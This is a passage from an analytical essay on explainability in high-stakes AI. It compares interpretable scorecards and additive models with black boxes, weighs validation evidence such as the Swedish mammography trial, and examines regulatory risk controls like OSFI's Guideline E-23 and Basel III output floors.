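Even so, Babic and Cohen don't want to ban black boxes. Simple rules are hard to build from thousands of inputs, some interpretable models will be less accurate, and a general ban could hold back innovation. They think it better to "face those trade-offs head on" than to pretend that an explanation removes them. An organisation should start from an interpretable model and move to an opaque one only with evidence that it is more suitable. In organ allocation and criminal justice, they would accept some loss of accuracy so that people can see the reasons for a decision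 and appeal it.

In *Explainable AI Policy*, a 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider see little harm in using black boxes with post-hoc explanations for advertising or web search. In policing, finance and health care, they would allow such explanations only as a last resort, if at all. They complain that policy documents demand "explainability" without distinguishing models people can read from those explained by a second model that approximates them. For instance, Canada's impact-assessment tool for automated decisions requires a meaningful explanation when certain systems deny someone a service, but does not specify what technically counts as one. They want policymakers to ask first who needs the explanation, for what purpose, and how much harm the system could do.

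That is good advice, and it fits the different needs of applicants, validators and supervisors. Their technical proposal is less convincing. They suggest identifying the most important features before building the model, and claim that the result is fully interpretable whatever algorithm processes those features. But knowing a model's inputs does not show how it combines them. The network that predicted law students' grades was unreadable even though its three inputs were known. All three also run PolyML, a company with its own technique for building explainable models, so they have a commercial interest in the proposal.

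### How to read a scorecard

A scorecard is a short linear model with whole-number points. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* recommends scorecards mainly for tasks where each input has a clear influence on the outcome, and gives credit risk and health records as examples. Rudin prints one with five lines that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Two or more prior arrests add a point, a longer record adds another, and so does any arrest for breaking a local ordinance. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. The total then gives the risk:

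| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1%. A 40-year-old with the same record scores 0 and has a predicted risk of 26.9%. The predicted risk is $1/(1+e^{-(s-1)})$, where $s$ is the score, so each extra point multiplies the predicted odds of arrest by about 2.7. Anyone can work through the whole calculation, which makes the scorecard transparent in the strictest sense.

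An *additive model* relaxes the form. It replaces the fixed points with a curve $f_j$ for each feature and adds up the values:

$$g(E[Y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Here $E[Y]$ is the predicted outcome, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, and $g$ converts the prediction to a scale on which the contributions add up, usually the logarithm of the odds when the prediction is a probability. To explain a prediction, the lender reads the contribution of each of the applicant's values from the matching curve. The *explainable boosting machine*, a popular additive model, learns these curves by fitting thousands of small decision trees, each to a single feature.

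The basic additive form cannot represent features that matter only in combination. Suppose the formula of the invented credit model, $0.2 + 0.4\,x_1x_2$, gives the true default rates, and the lender replaces it with the best-fitting additive model:

$$0.1 + 0.2\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2$$

The new model uses the coefficients LIME produced when all four copies counted equally. These coefficients only approximated the original model, but they describe the new one exactly because they define it. The error is now in the predictions. An applicant with both a missed payment and high debt has a true risk of 0.6, but the new model predicts 0.5, so a lender that refuses only risks above 0.5 would approve her loan.

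The usual remedy is to add terms for pairs of features. In this example, one such term restores the correct formula and the model stays readable. With more features, the terms soon become hard to follow. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) shows this with data on bicycle rentals, which peak at commuting times on working days and around midday on days off. A plain additive model averages the two patterns into one curve. A model with pairwise terms separates them, but the reader has to combine one curve with seven two-dimensional surfaces to find the effect of the hour. The paper proposes separate curves for working days and days off, which closed 83% of the gap in error between the plain and pairwise models. Participants in a 25-person study also answered questions more accurately from such curves than from the pairwise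 heatmaps.

Experts can struggle with these terms too. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained an explainable boosting machine on loans from the American platform Lending Club. They read its pairwise term for income and loan size as implying that high earners with small loans were more likely to default than low earners with large ones, which makes no financial sense. But the model adds that term to separate curves for income and loan size, both of which looked reasonable, so the term alone does not show who is riskier overall. They found that including nine pairwise terms improved one accuracy measure by at most 0.4%, so a lender could drop them with little loss of accuracy.

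### What a readable model leaves unexplained

A defendant who reads Rudin's scorecard learns that being 24 adds a point to her score and being 25 does not, but not why the cutoff is there. Being 24 adds one point because that value did well in a computer search, which looked for the combination of whole numbers between −10 and 10 that best balances fit to past cases against the number of lines on the scorecard. Rudin states that the weights in such a model do not show what causes crime.

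Correlated features make the weights still harder to interpret. Suppose applicants' monthly salaries and bank deposits are almost always equal. A model that gives salary a weight of 2 and deposits a weight of 0 will make nearly the same predictions as one that gives each a weight of 1, or one that puts all the weight on deposits. All three models are readable, but an applicant would get a different explanation from each. Rudin regards the choice among such models as an advantage, because an expert can pick the one that makes the most sense. But the reason an applicant receives then depends partly on which of the equally good models the expert picked.

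Correlation can also hide the influence of a feature that is not among the model's inputs. A reader can confirm that a reoffending scorecard does not use race as an input, but she needs data about the people it scores to learn how far prior arrests act as a stand-in for race. Transparency shows how the model calculates, but a court or a regulator may want to know more than that.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

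One argument holds that requiring interpretability must reduce performance. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them cannot perform better than the best model overall. Babic and Cohen cite a formal version of this argument by Dziugaite and colleagues. But the argument does not show how large the difference is, and the difference may be too small to matter.

Rudin gives a reason to expect little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. When data is limited, there are usually many models that make different predictions but are about equally accurate, which researchers call a *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin offers this as a theory and adds that such a model may be hard to find.

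Credit data give some support to both sides. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The black box in these comparisons is XGBoost, a standard choice for tabular data that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Schwartz and colleagues tested it on Lending Club loans issued after those in the training data. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) used a Taiwanese default dataset and survey data from four East African countries, where the task was to predict who has a bank account.

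| Data | Interpretable model | AUC | XGBoost AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | Explainable boosting machine | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| Lending Club | Logistic regression | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| Taiwan | Logistic scorecard | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| East Africa | Logistic scorecard | 0.854 | 0.873 |

On the Lending Club data, the additive model is slightly ahead, but the gap is negligible and should not count for much, since Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively. They also found that ten of the 87 features were enough for nearly the same accuracy. They used SHAP on the black box to help choose the ten. This is a safe use of a post-hoc explanation because testing the new model would reveal a bad choice.

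The Taiwanese gap of 0.056 is large enough to matter to a lender. It is in line with a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, cited by Kanziga and colleagues, in which combining many models raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. But a logistic scorecard is less flexible than an explainable boosting machine, so the comparison may overstate how much AUC a lender has to give up for a readable model.

Kanziga and colleagues try to avoid the choice by adding an XGBoost correction to a readable logistic scorecard and measuring how much of each prediction comes from the scorecard. The hybrid matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data. In East Africa, however, predictions for people with at most primary education were classed as mostly opaque 32 percentage points more often than those for people with more schooling. The gap between rural and urban people was 18 points. Part of these gaps may come from the measure, which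 Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge tends to rate a prediction as more readable when the scorecard gives a high probability. Still, a hybrid that is readable on average can be opaque for the people who most need an explanation.

Medical data in tables show a similar pattern. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine, which is interpretable, with XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, and TabICL, a large neural network pre-trained to make predictions from tables. The explainable boosting machine and XGBoost both scored 0.8430 and TabICL scored 0.8440, a difference well below the 0.005 threshold set in advance for one that would matter. The explainable boosting machine also made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

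Results are more mixed across larger collections of datasets. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) reports that points-based scores came close to XGBoost on many tasks, but XGBoost was better on average. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting quantities. No method was reliably best at sorting cases into two classes, so a lender has to try several rather than pick one from a ranking. The methods that aimed for very compact models took much longer to train.

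Comparisons on a fixed dataset can miss one benefit of a readable model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes uses. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Only the stricter rule requires a definition of "equally well", such as the margin of 0.005 used in the cardiovascular study. The milder rule would produce the evidence that Babic and Cohen's presumption depends on.

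Neither rule helps much where no interpretable alternative exists. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, although boosted trees usually outperform them on tabular data. For images, a scorecard with a line for each pixel would be useless. Rudin instead proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from, and the comparisons are steps in the calculation itself. But the network also learns its own measure of resemblance, so a user can see which parts it matched but not why they counted as similar.

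For text, interpretable models are largely no longer an alternative to black boxes. Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli instead proposes having a large language model extract facts from documents and pass them to a readable probability model, which would do the reasoning. An official could then inspect how a benefits decision followed from the facts. Extracting the facts would still depend on the language model, and Leonelli describes that step as unsolved.

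## The view that testing matters more than explanation

Where no interpretable model is good enough, as with many image tasks and most text tasks, an organisation can still measure how often an opaque model is right. Some philosophers and medical researchers think the decision to rely on the model should depend on this measurement, even if no one can explain how the model works.

Medicine already accepts many drugs without an explanation of how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although nobody is sure why it works. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases that medical AI should face the same standard. *"Just" accuracy?*, an article on fairness in medical AI, summarises him as saying that doctors often cannot explain how a treatment works and that this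 deprives patients of nothing they are owed. London puts the most weight on evidence that a system is accurate.

Medical history also gives a reason to distrust explanations that merely sound right. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that this plausible theory was false.

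The comparison with drugs is weaker in one respect, because evidence about a model goes out of date faster than evidence about a drug. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on local scanners, record-keeping and treatment habits, and its developer may replace it with a new version next year.

### Reliability as a reason to believe an output

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, set out a theory of when a doctor may believe an opaque model's output. They first object that the program that produces a heatmap or a decision tree to explain a black box is also an algorithm, and the doctor may understand it no better than the model. Someone must then show that the explaining program is trustworthy, and a further explanation would raise the same question.

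This objection is too strong when applied to LIME, whose procedure is short and public. But checking LIME's outputs against the model's is a form of testing.

Their alternative is *computational reliabilism*. A person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Suppose a hospital has a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Its staff may trust a dose because the system is reliable, even if none of them can follow the calculation. To judge reliability, Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

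- Verification compares the program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or only some poor simplification in it.
- A history of implementations records which designs and methods have worked before and which have failed.
- Expert knowledge covers the judgement of the specialists who build, assess and use the system.

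They propose transparency as an additional indicator. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

Even on this theory, high accuracy alone does not justify believing a system's output. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify the people in some 1,850 identity photographs as criminals or non-criminals. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in believing from a face that someone is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not take into account. He therefore adds indicators for how well a system fits established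 knowledge of its subject and whether it has survived debate and replication by others.

This makes the theory more credible but harder to apply. Durán gives no general rule for weighing the indicators and doesn't say what to do when they conflict, so two hospitals that agree on all the evidence about a model could disagree about whether it is reliable.

Reliability can also justify believing an algorithm's output without showing how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the output and both are putting safety first, so they cannot use the algorithm's reliability to decide who is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the argument compelling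 but still see reasons to fear such algorithms, starting with this gap between believing an output and being justified in acting on it. *"Just" accuracy?* adds that when a hospital allocates scarce resources, a fair procedure requires explanation as well as accuracy.

### Other remedies for opacity

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether the black-box problem exists in the form most people assume. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as a justified decision or protection from discrimination. If there are other ways to get those things, treating the lack of interpretability as the problem rules out good solutions.

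The three worries that Hatherley and colleagues borrowed from her can be tested against this claim. A doctor who needs to justify accepting an output can cite evidence that the system is reliable, as Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge. A lender looking for discrimination can compare the model's error rates across groups, which requires outputs and outcomes but no explanation of how the model works. Cases where a doctor disagrees with a model's output are more difficult. A track record shows which is right more often in similar cases, but the doctor may have noticed something that makes this patient different.

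The best-known argument in health care for testing over explanation is Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam's *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection from bias that supporters promise, at least for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve these goals.

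Explanations still have a use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems and catch their flaws. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether doctors should rely on explanations when treating patients. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept some of the critics' concerns but defend explanations for clinical use.

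### What adequate testing contains

Developers normally hold back part of their data and test the finished model on it. This catches a model that has memorised its training cases. But the held-back cases come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the rest, so a model that relies on a peculiarity of those hospitals will still do well on the test. A stronger testing programme has five further parts.

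- External data come from places that contributed nothing to the training. They can expose a model that depends on one hospital's equipment or one lender's customers.
- Separate results for subgroups show failures that an average conceals. A model that is right for 95% of patients overall could be right for only 60% of a group that makes up a twentieth of them.
- Data from a later period show whether accuracy survives changes in the population, the equipment and the way staff work.
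- A prospective trial uses the model on new cases as they arrive, preferably with random assignment, and so measures what happens when people act on its outputs.
- Monitoring after release keeps comparing outputs with outcomes, so that the organisation can correct or withdraw a model that gets worse.

Supporters of explanations also ask for much of this. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial introducing research on explanation methods, calls for external and prospective validation and attention to subgroups before clinical use. It treats a faithful explanation and a benefit to patients as separate properties that each need their own evidence.

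### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden shows how much testing can establish about an opaque model. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a commercial system called Transpara first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10, which came from roughly a tenth of the women.

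Transpara uses deep learning, and its developers built and tested it with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that radiologists saw its risk score for every woman. If the score was 8 or higher, they could also see marks around suspicious spots, each with its own score from 1 to 98. Their instructions were to read the image without the marks first, and to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further examination unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

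The system gave no reasons for its scores. The radiologist could use a mark to find the tissue and judge it herself. This helped her check the output but did not show her how the network had reached it.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the remaining results in *The Lancet*.

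| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial succeeded. The 12% fall could still be due to chance.

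The gain in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, based on the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade *in situ* cancers, which have not invaded surrounding tissue and are among the most likely to be harmless. This makes it less likely that the system was mostly finding harmless cancers.

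The trial covers much of the list above. It was prospective and randomised, and the improvement in sensitivity held across age groups and levels of breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without it. But the researchers collected no data on race or ethnicity, every mammogram came from one manufacturer's machines, and radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read them all.

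This is strong evidence that an opaque model can improve care without explanations. The trial doesn't show that explanations are useless, because no group of radiologists received them. It also didn't test the network working alone, since a radiologist read every mammogram. When the software failed to process 342 of them, those women received standard care. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine but not against every system that lacks explanations.

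### What testing can miss

The main objection to relying on tests is that they provide evidence only about conditions like those tested. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct for the hospitals in the data because they usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved lives. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who could go home, it would have sent home people who needed that care.

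More data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because data from any hospital that treated asthma aggressively would have confirmed the prediction. Defenders of testing can reply that the network had passed a test for predicting deaths under existing care but had not been tested for deciding who should receive care. A prospective trial of that use would probably have revealed the danger, though it would have harmed patients in the trial.

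The same difficulty arises when a model is used in a new place. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally, and gives IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example. Despite its reported success in the United States, only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched or came close to local clinicians' judgements. The clinicians may have been wrong rather than the system, but the American results could not establish how well it would work elsewhere. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers this problem one of the two main reasons why opacity matters in medicine. People who do not know what a model relies on will find it hard to predict where it will stop working, though explanations may or may not be able to tell them.

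Broader tests and monitoring reduce these risks. A hospital can test the model on records of its own past patients before adopting it and monitor the results afterwards. Some failures would still go undetected.

Testing can miss rare failures, for example. If a particular kind of error never occurs in $n$ independent cases, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about $3/n$. For the 53,043 women in the AI group, that limit is about 1 in 18,000. A national programme that screens a million women could still have more than 50 such errors without contradicting the trial.

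Other failures take a long time to detect. The last women joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. A clinic that monitored the same outcome could wait two years or more to learn that its system had begun to miss cancers. It could notice much sooner if the number of cancers found fell suddenly, but a small decline would be hard to tell from chance. Meanwhile, the software changes. The trial tested Transpara 1.7.0, and *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* used version 1.7.1 with a different manufacturer's equipment. Such a small update may make no difference, but the trial cannot confirm that.

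Lenders have a harder problem, because some of their errors never show up in the outcomes. A bank that approves a bad loan eventually sees the default, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no loan to observe, and its records will never show that the model was wrong.

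## The view that explanations should support risk controls

The fourth position in the dispute treats explanations as one input to *compensating controls*, which are safeguards that an organisation adds because it cannot fully understand a model. For example, a bank that never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid can still limit the harm its model does. It could send refusals close to the threshold to a loan officer, or lend small sums to a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse and see who repays. Neither step requires anyone to understand the model.

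Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue for this view in detail in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. The opinions in the paper are their own. They accept that banks will want to use some models the banks cannot fully explain, and consider what supervisors should ask for in return. They propose building on procedures that banks already apply to simpler models.

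### From inventory to withdrawal

*Model risk management* covers an organisation's procedures for approving, testing, monitoring and limiting the models it relies on. The Federal Reserve points out that even a sound model carries high risk if people misuse it, so these procedures apply to accurate models too.

*Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027, is one of the more detailed versions of this view. It comes from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers. Suppose one of those banks wants to replace its scorecard for small-business loans with a neural network.

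The bank records the network in an inventory, along with its owner, data sources, approved uses and known limitations. If the bank's tools can explain single decisions but not the network's overall behaviour, the inventory should list that as a limitation.

The network also needs a risk rating. OSFI suggests basing the rating on factors such as the size of the loan portfolio, the effect on customers, the reliability of the data, and the model's complexity and autonomy. Poor explainability can raise the rating, since some regulators, such as Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, treat it as part of a model's complexity. A higher rating means more frequent and thorough reviews, and approval by someone more senior. The rating measures the risk before any safeguards, so the bank cannot lower it by planning to monitor the network closely.

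At the design stage, the network's owner states what it is for and considers how much explanation that use requires and whether a black box would need other controls. Settling this early helps because a team that has already seen a gain in accuracy may be tempted to relax the requirement for explanation.

A reviewer who did not build the network then validates it. He examines the data and the method and compares the predictions with actual defaults, a step called *outcomes analysis*. Global explanations can give him things to test. If they suggest that a firm's postcode matters more than its debts, he can ask the developers why and have them retrain the network without the postcode. He must also judge whether the network is explainable enough for its intended use.

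The reviewer reports to the person or committee that approves models. OSFI lets institutions approve a model with known weaknesses if compensating controls are in place, or if the people involved with the model justify using it anyway. A committee that finds the explanations too weak for full automation could, for example, restrict the network to loans under £50,000.

When the bank puts the network into service, it reviews the explainability requirements again and gives explanations to the staff who need them. A loan officer, for example, might receive the main factors behind each refusal. The bank then monitors the network's accuracy, its data and how staff use it, and starts a new review if a preset threshold is breached. Explanations can supply some of the warning signs. If they show that the network has started to rely on different features, it may deserve a closer look before any of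 the new loans have had time to default.

The bank withdraws the network if it fails badly, breaches its thresholds repeatedly, or needs overruling too often. OSFI expects banks to keep retired models for a period as a benchmark or fallback, so the bank could return to the old scorecard if it had to switch the network off. Explanations of the network's bad decisions might then help staff find the cause and check whether other models share it.

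### Explainability as a matter of degree

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable will often have to accept "yes, to a certain extent" as the answer. How much explanation is enough depends on the model's use. A bank should be able to explain a model that sets its capital more fully than one that helps staff search documents. For complex models, they suggest requiring several explanation methods, since a method that suits a customer may give a validator little information.

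They also list five limits of current methods:

- An explanation may not match what the model actually did.
- A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation that holds for some cases may fail for a wider population.
- Nobody has a generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible, and someone can manipulate a model so that it produces misleading ones.

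These limits do less harm when an explanation only prompts a test. A validator who investigates a suspicious postcode effect and finds nothing wrong has wasted an afternoon, but a committee that approves a model because its explanations look sensible takes a much greater risk, since it could approve a faulty model.

Many of the existing rules predate advanced AI and do not mention explainability, but they implicitly require it. Directors have to understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them, and banks have to document each model's theory and assumptions. These requirements are stricter for riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain is likely to be rated high-risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the strictest requirements therefore apply to the models least able to meet them.

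A model that people understand poorly should get more scrutiny, and this demand is unreasonable only if an explanation is the sole way to meet it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it included other companies' models. Rules for such bought-in models vary widely in the alternatives they allow. Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a bought-in model is unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it, which, read literally, would rule out most large neural networks.

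Pérez-Cruz and colleagues favour letting a supervisor grant a bank a waiver to use a model that falls short of the explainability standard but performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, the supervisor would consider how risky the use is, and the bank would have to add sufficient safeguards. They argue that a flat ban on such models could stop banks and insurers from using better tools to manage their own risks.

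The waiver would be hard to apply consistently. A supervisor can only tell whether a shortfall is limited by measuring it, and the fourth item on their own list is the lack of an accepted way to do so. They also give no figure for "significantly better". Two supervisors with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions, and the safeguards would have to compensate for that inconsistency too.

### What the safeguards can catch

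The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as less likely to die is a hard test for these safeguards, because its predictions were correct for the hospitals in its data.

Stability testing means running a model repeatedly and under varying conditions to see whether its outputs stay consistent. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want frequent tests, some run by outsiders. Such a test would catch a credit model that scored the same firm differently on different days. The pneumonia model would probably have passed, since it could have rated asthmatic patients as low-risk every time.

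Data governance, which covers how an organisation collects, checks and documents its data, might have done better. If someone had documented how the hospitals treated each group of patients, a reviewer could have noticed that the asthmatic patients survived because of intensive care, although a search for errors in the pneumonia records would have found none. Monitoring would have revealed the danger only after the hospital had started sending asthmatic patients home and some had died.

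Human oversight depends on what the human can see. A doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so an explanation that listed asthma as lowering a patient's risk would probably alarm her, while a low risk score alone might not. The explanation can be incomplete and still serve this purpose, as long as it includes asthma.

The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), adds conditions for human oversight. The IAIS wants the people who oversee a model to be trained to spot false, biased or unfair results and to be independent of the team that developed it. It also recognises that oversight is harder when an insurer buys a system and cannot see its code or training data. It then suggests mechanical checks on inputs and outputs, a backup system, and a "kill switch" that stops the model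 under conditions set in advance.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a similar automatic halt, which they call a circuit breaker. A lender might set its network to stop if the daily approval rate doubled. A circuit breaker can limit the damage from a sudden fault overnight, when nobody is watching. It cannot respond to a condition nobody thought to specify, and the pneumonia model would have given no sudden signal.

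Limits on use would have protected the asthmatic patients completely. The hospital could have used the model to forecast deaths under existing care and forbidden staff to use it to decide who could go home. The IAIS describes a comparable limit for insurers, who could use complex systems to challenge or fine-tune a traditional model but not to replace it. The insurer gives up some of the complex system's accuracy, but a person can still follow the model that sets the price.

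### Output floors

Banking has a safeguard that applies to a model's outputs. Regulators require banks to hold capital in proportion to their *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Many banks use the regulator's standard weights, but some have permission to calculate weights with their own models, which often gives a lower total and lets them hold less capital.

Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, limits the reduction. A bank's total may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If $s$ is the standard total and $m$ is the total from the bank's models, the bank must use

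$$\max(m,\; 0.725\,s)$$

If the standard figure is 100 and the models give 60, the bank has to use 72.5. It would still have to use 72.5 if a fault in the models had produced 30. The models can lower the figure by at most 27.5, and the supervisor can be sure of that without knowing how they work.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI models in capital calculations under a stricter floor, or only for certain kinds of risk and exposure. With a floor of 85%, for example, a bank whose standardised calculation gives 100 would have to use at least 85, even if its own model gives a lower figure.

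If the loans are as safe as the models estimate, the floor makes the bank hold capital against 72.5 when 60 would have been enough, and the bank gains nothing from improving the models further. The floor also limits how far a model can reduce the bank's capital, but it doesn't limit what the bank can lose on its loans. If the standard method badly underestimates some risk, 72.5% of its figure will be too low as well.

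The Basel III floor also applies to the bank's total, so it can miss a serious fault in one model. If a bank has ten portfolios, each with a standard figure of 100, the floor on the total is 725. If nine models give 85 each and the tenth wrongly gives 0, the total is 765, which is above the floor, so the floor has no effect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues refer to a floor on the risk weights that complex AI models produce. If supervisors applied that floor to each model separately, they would catch the fault in the tenth.

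Floors work for capital because a standard figure exists in the same units and the regulator cares mainly about the total. A limit on a lender's average error does not help an applicant who is refused a loan. A hospital could set a similar limit for individual patients, such as a rule that no asthmatic patient is sent home based on the model's score, but it would have to know about the asthma problem first.

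### What supervisors currently ask for

Insurance supervisors have been the most direct in endorsing the idea that other controls can make up for limited explainability. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) says in its *Draft Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2024) that systems which process images, text or video may be inherently hard to explain, and that, given their benefits, human oversight or data management can compensate for this. It still expects supervisors to require meaningful explanations of outcomes, especially where a system affects customers or an insurer's solvency. It adds that insurers could consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. The paper is advisory, because IAIS application papers contain no new requirements.

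The IAIS's sample explanations are less careful than its principles. One tells a driver that her premium depended mainly on her driving history ("40% impact"), her type of vehicle (30%) and her location (20%), and names SHAP as the method. A driver could easily conclude that a better record would cut her premium by up to 40%. SHAP values do not support that conclusion, for the same reason that "missed payment: +0.15" misled the refused borrower. The IAIS warns in a footnote that the tools have limitations and may need other safeguards, but the driver would not see that warning.

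American regulators give explanations a smaller role. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. They now say that evaluating a model's theory may matter for some models, while for others "interpretability measures" or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. Benchmarking can show that two models give different results for an applicant, and an explanation may suggest which feature accounts for the difference. Having both makes the difference easier for a validator to investigate, but a bank could rely on either under the guidance.

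The guidance is also weaker than its predecessor in one respect. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was withdrawing its own handbook on the subject. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that handbook required a decision on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. The new guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and *agentic* AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly, so banks have to work out suitable controls for them from their general risk management. The agencies said they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including these kinds.

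Canada's regulator, OSFI, applies the same principles to every kind of model. In the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*, it told firms that had asked about black boxes from outside suppliers that it would make no exception for these models, even when the supplier will not share documentation. A bank may still use a purchased model for limited purposes before validation is complete, if its exceptions policy permits this. The American agencies also accept that an urgent need may justify early use, and suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

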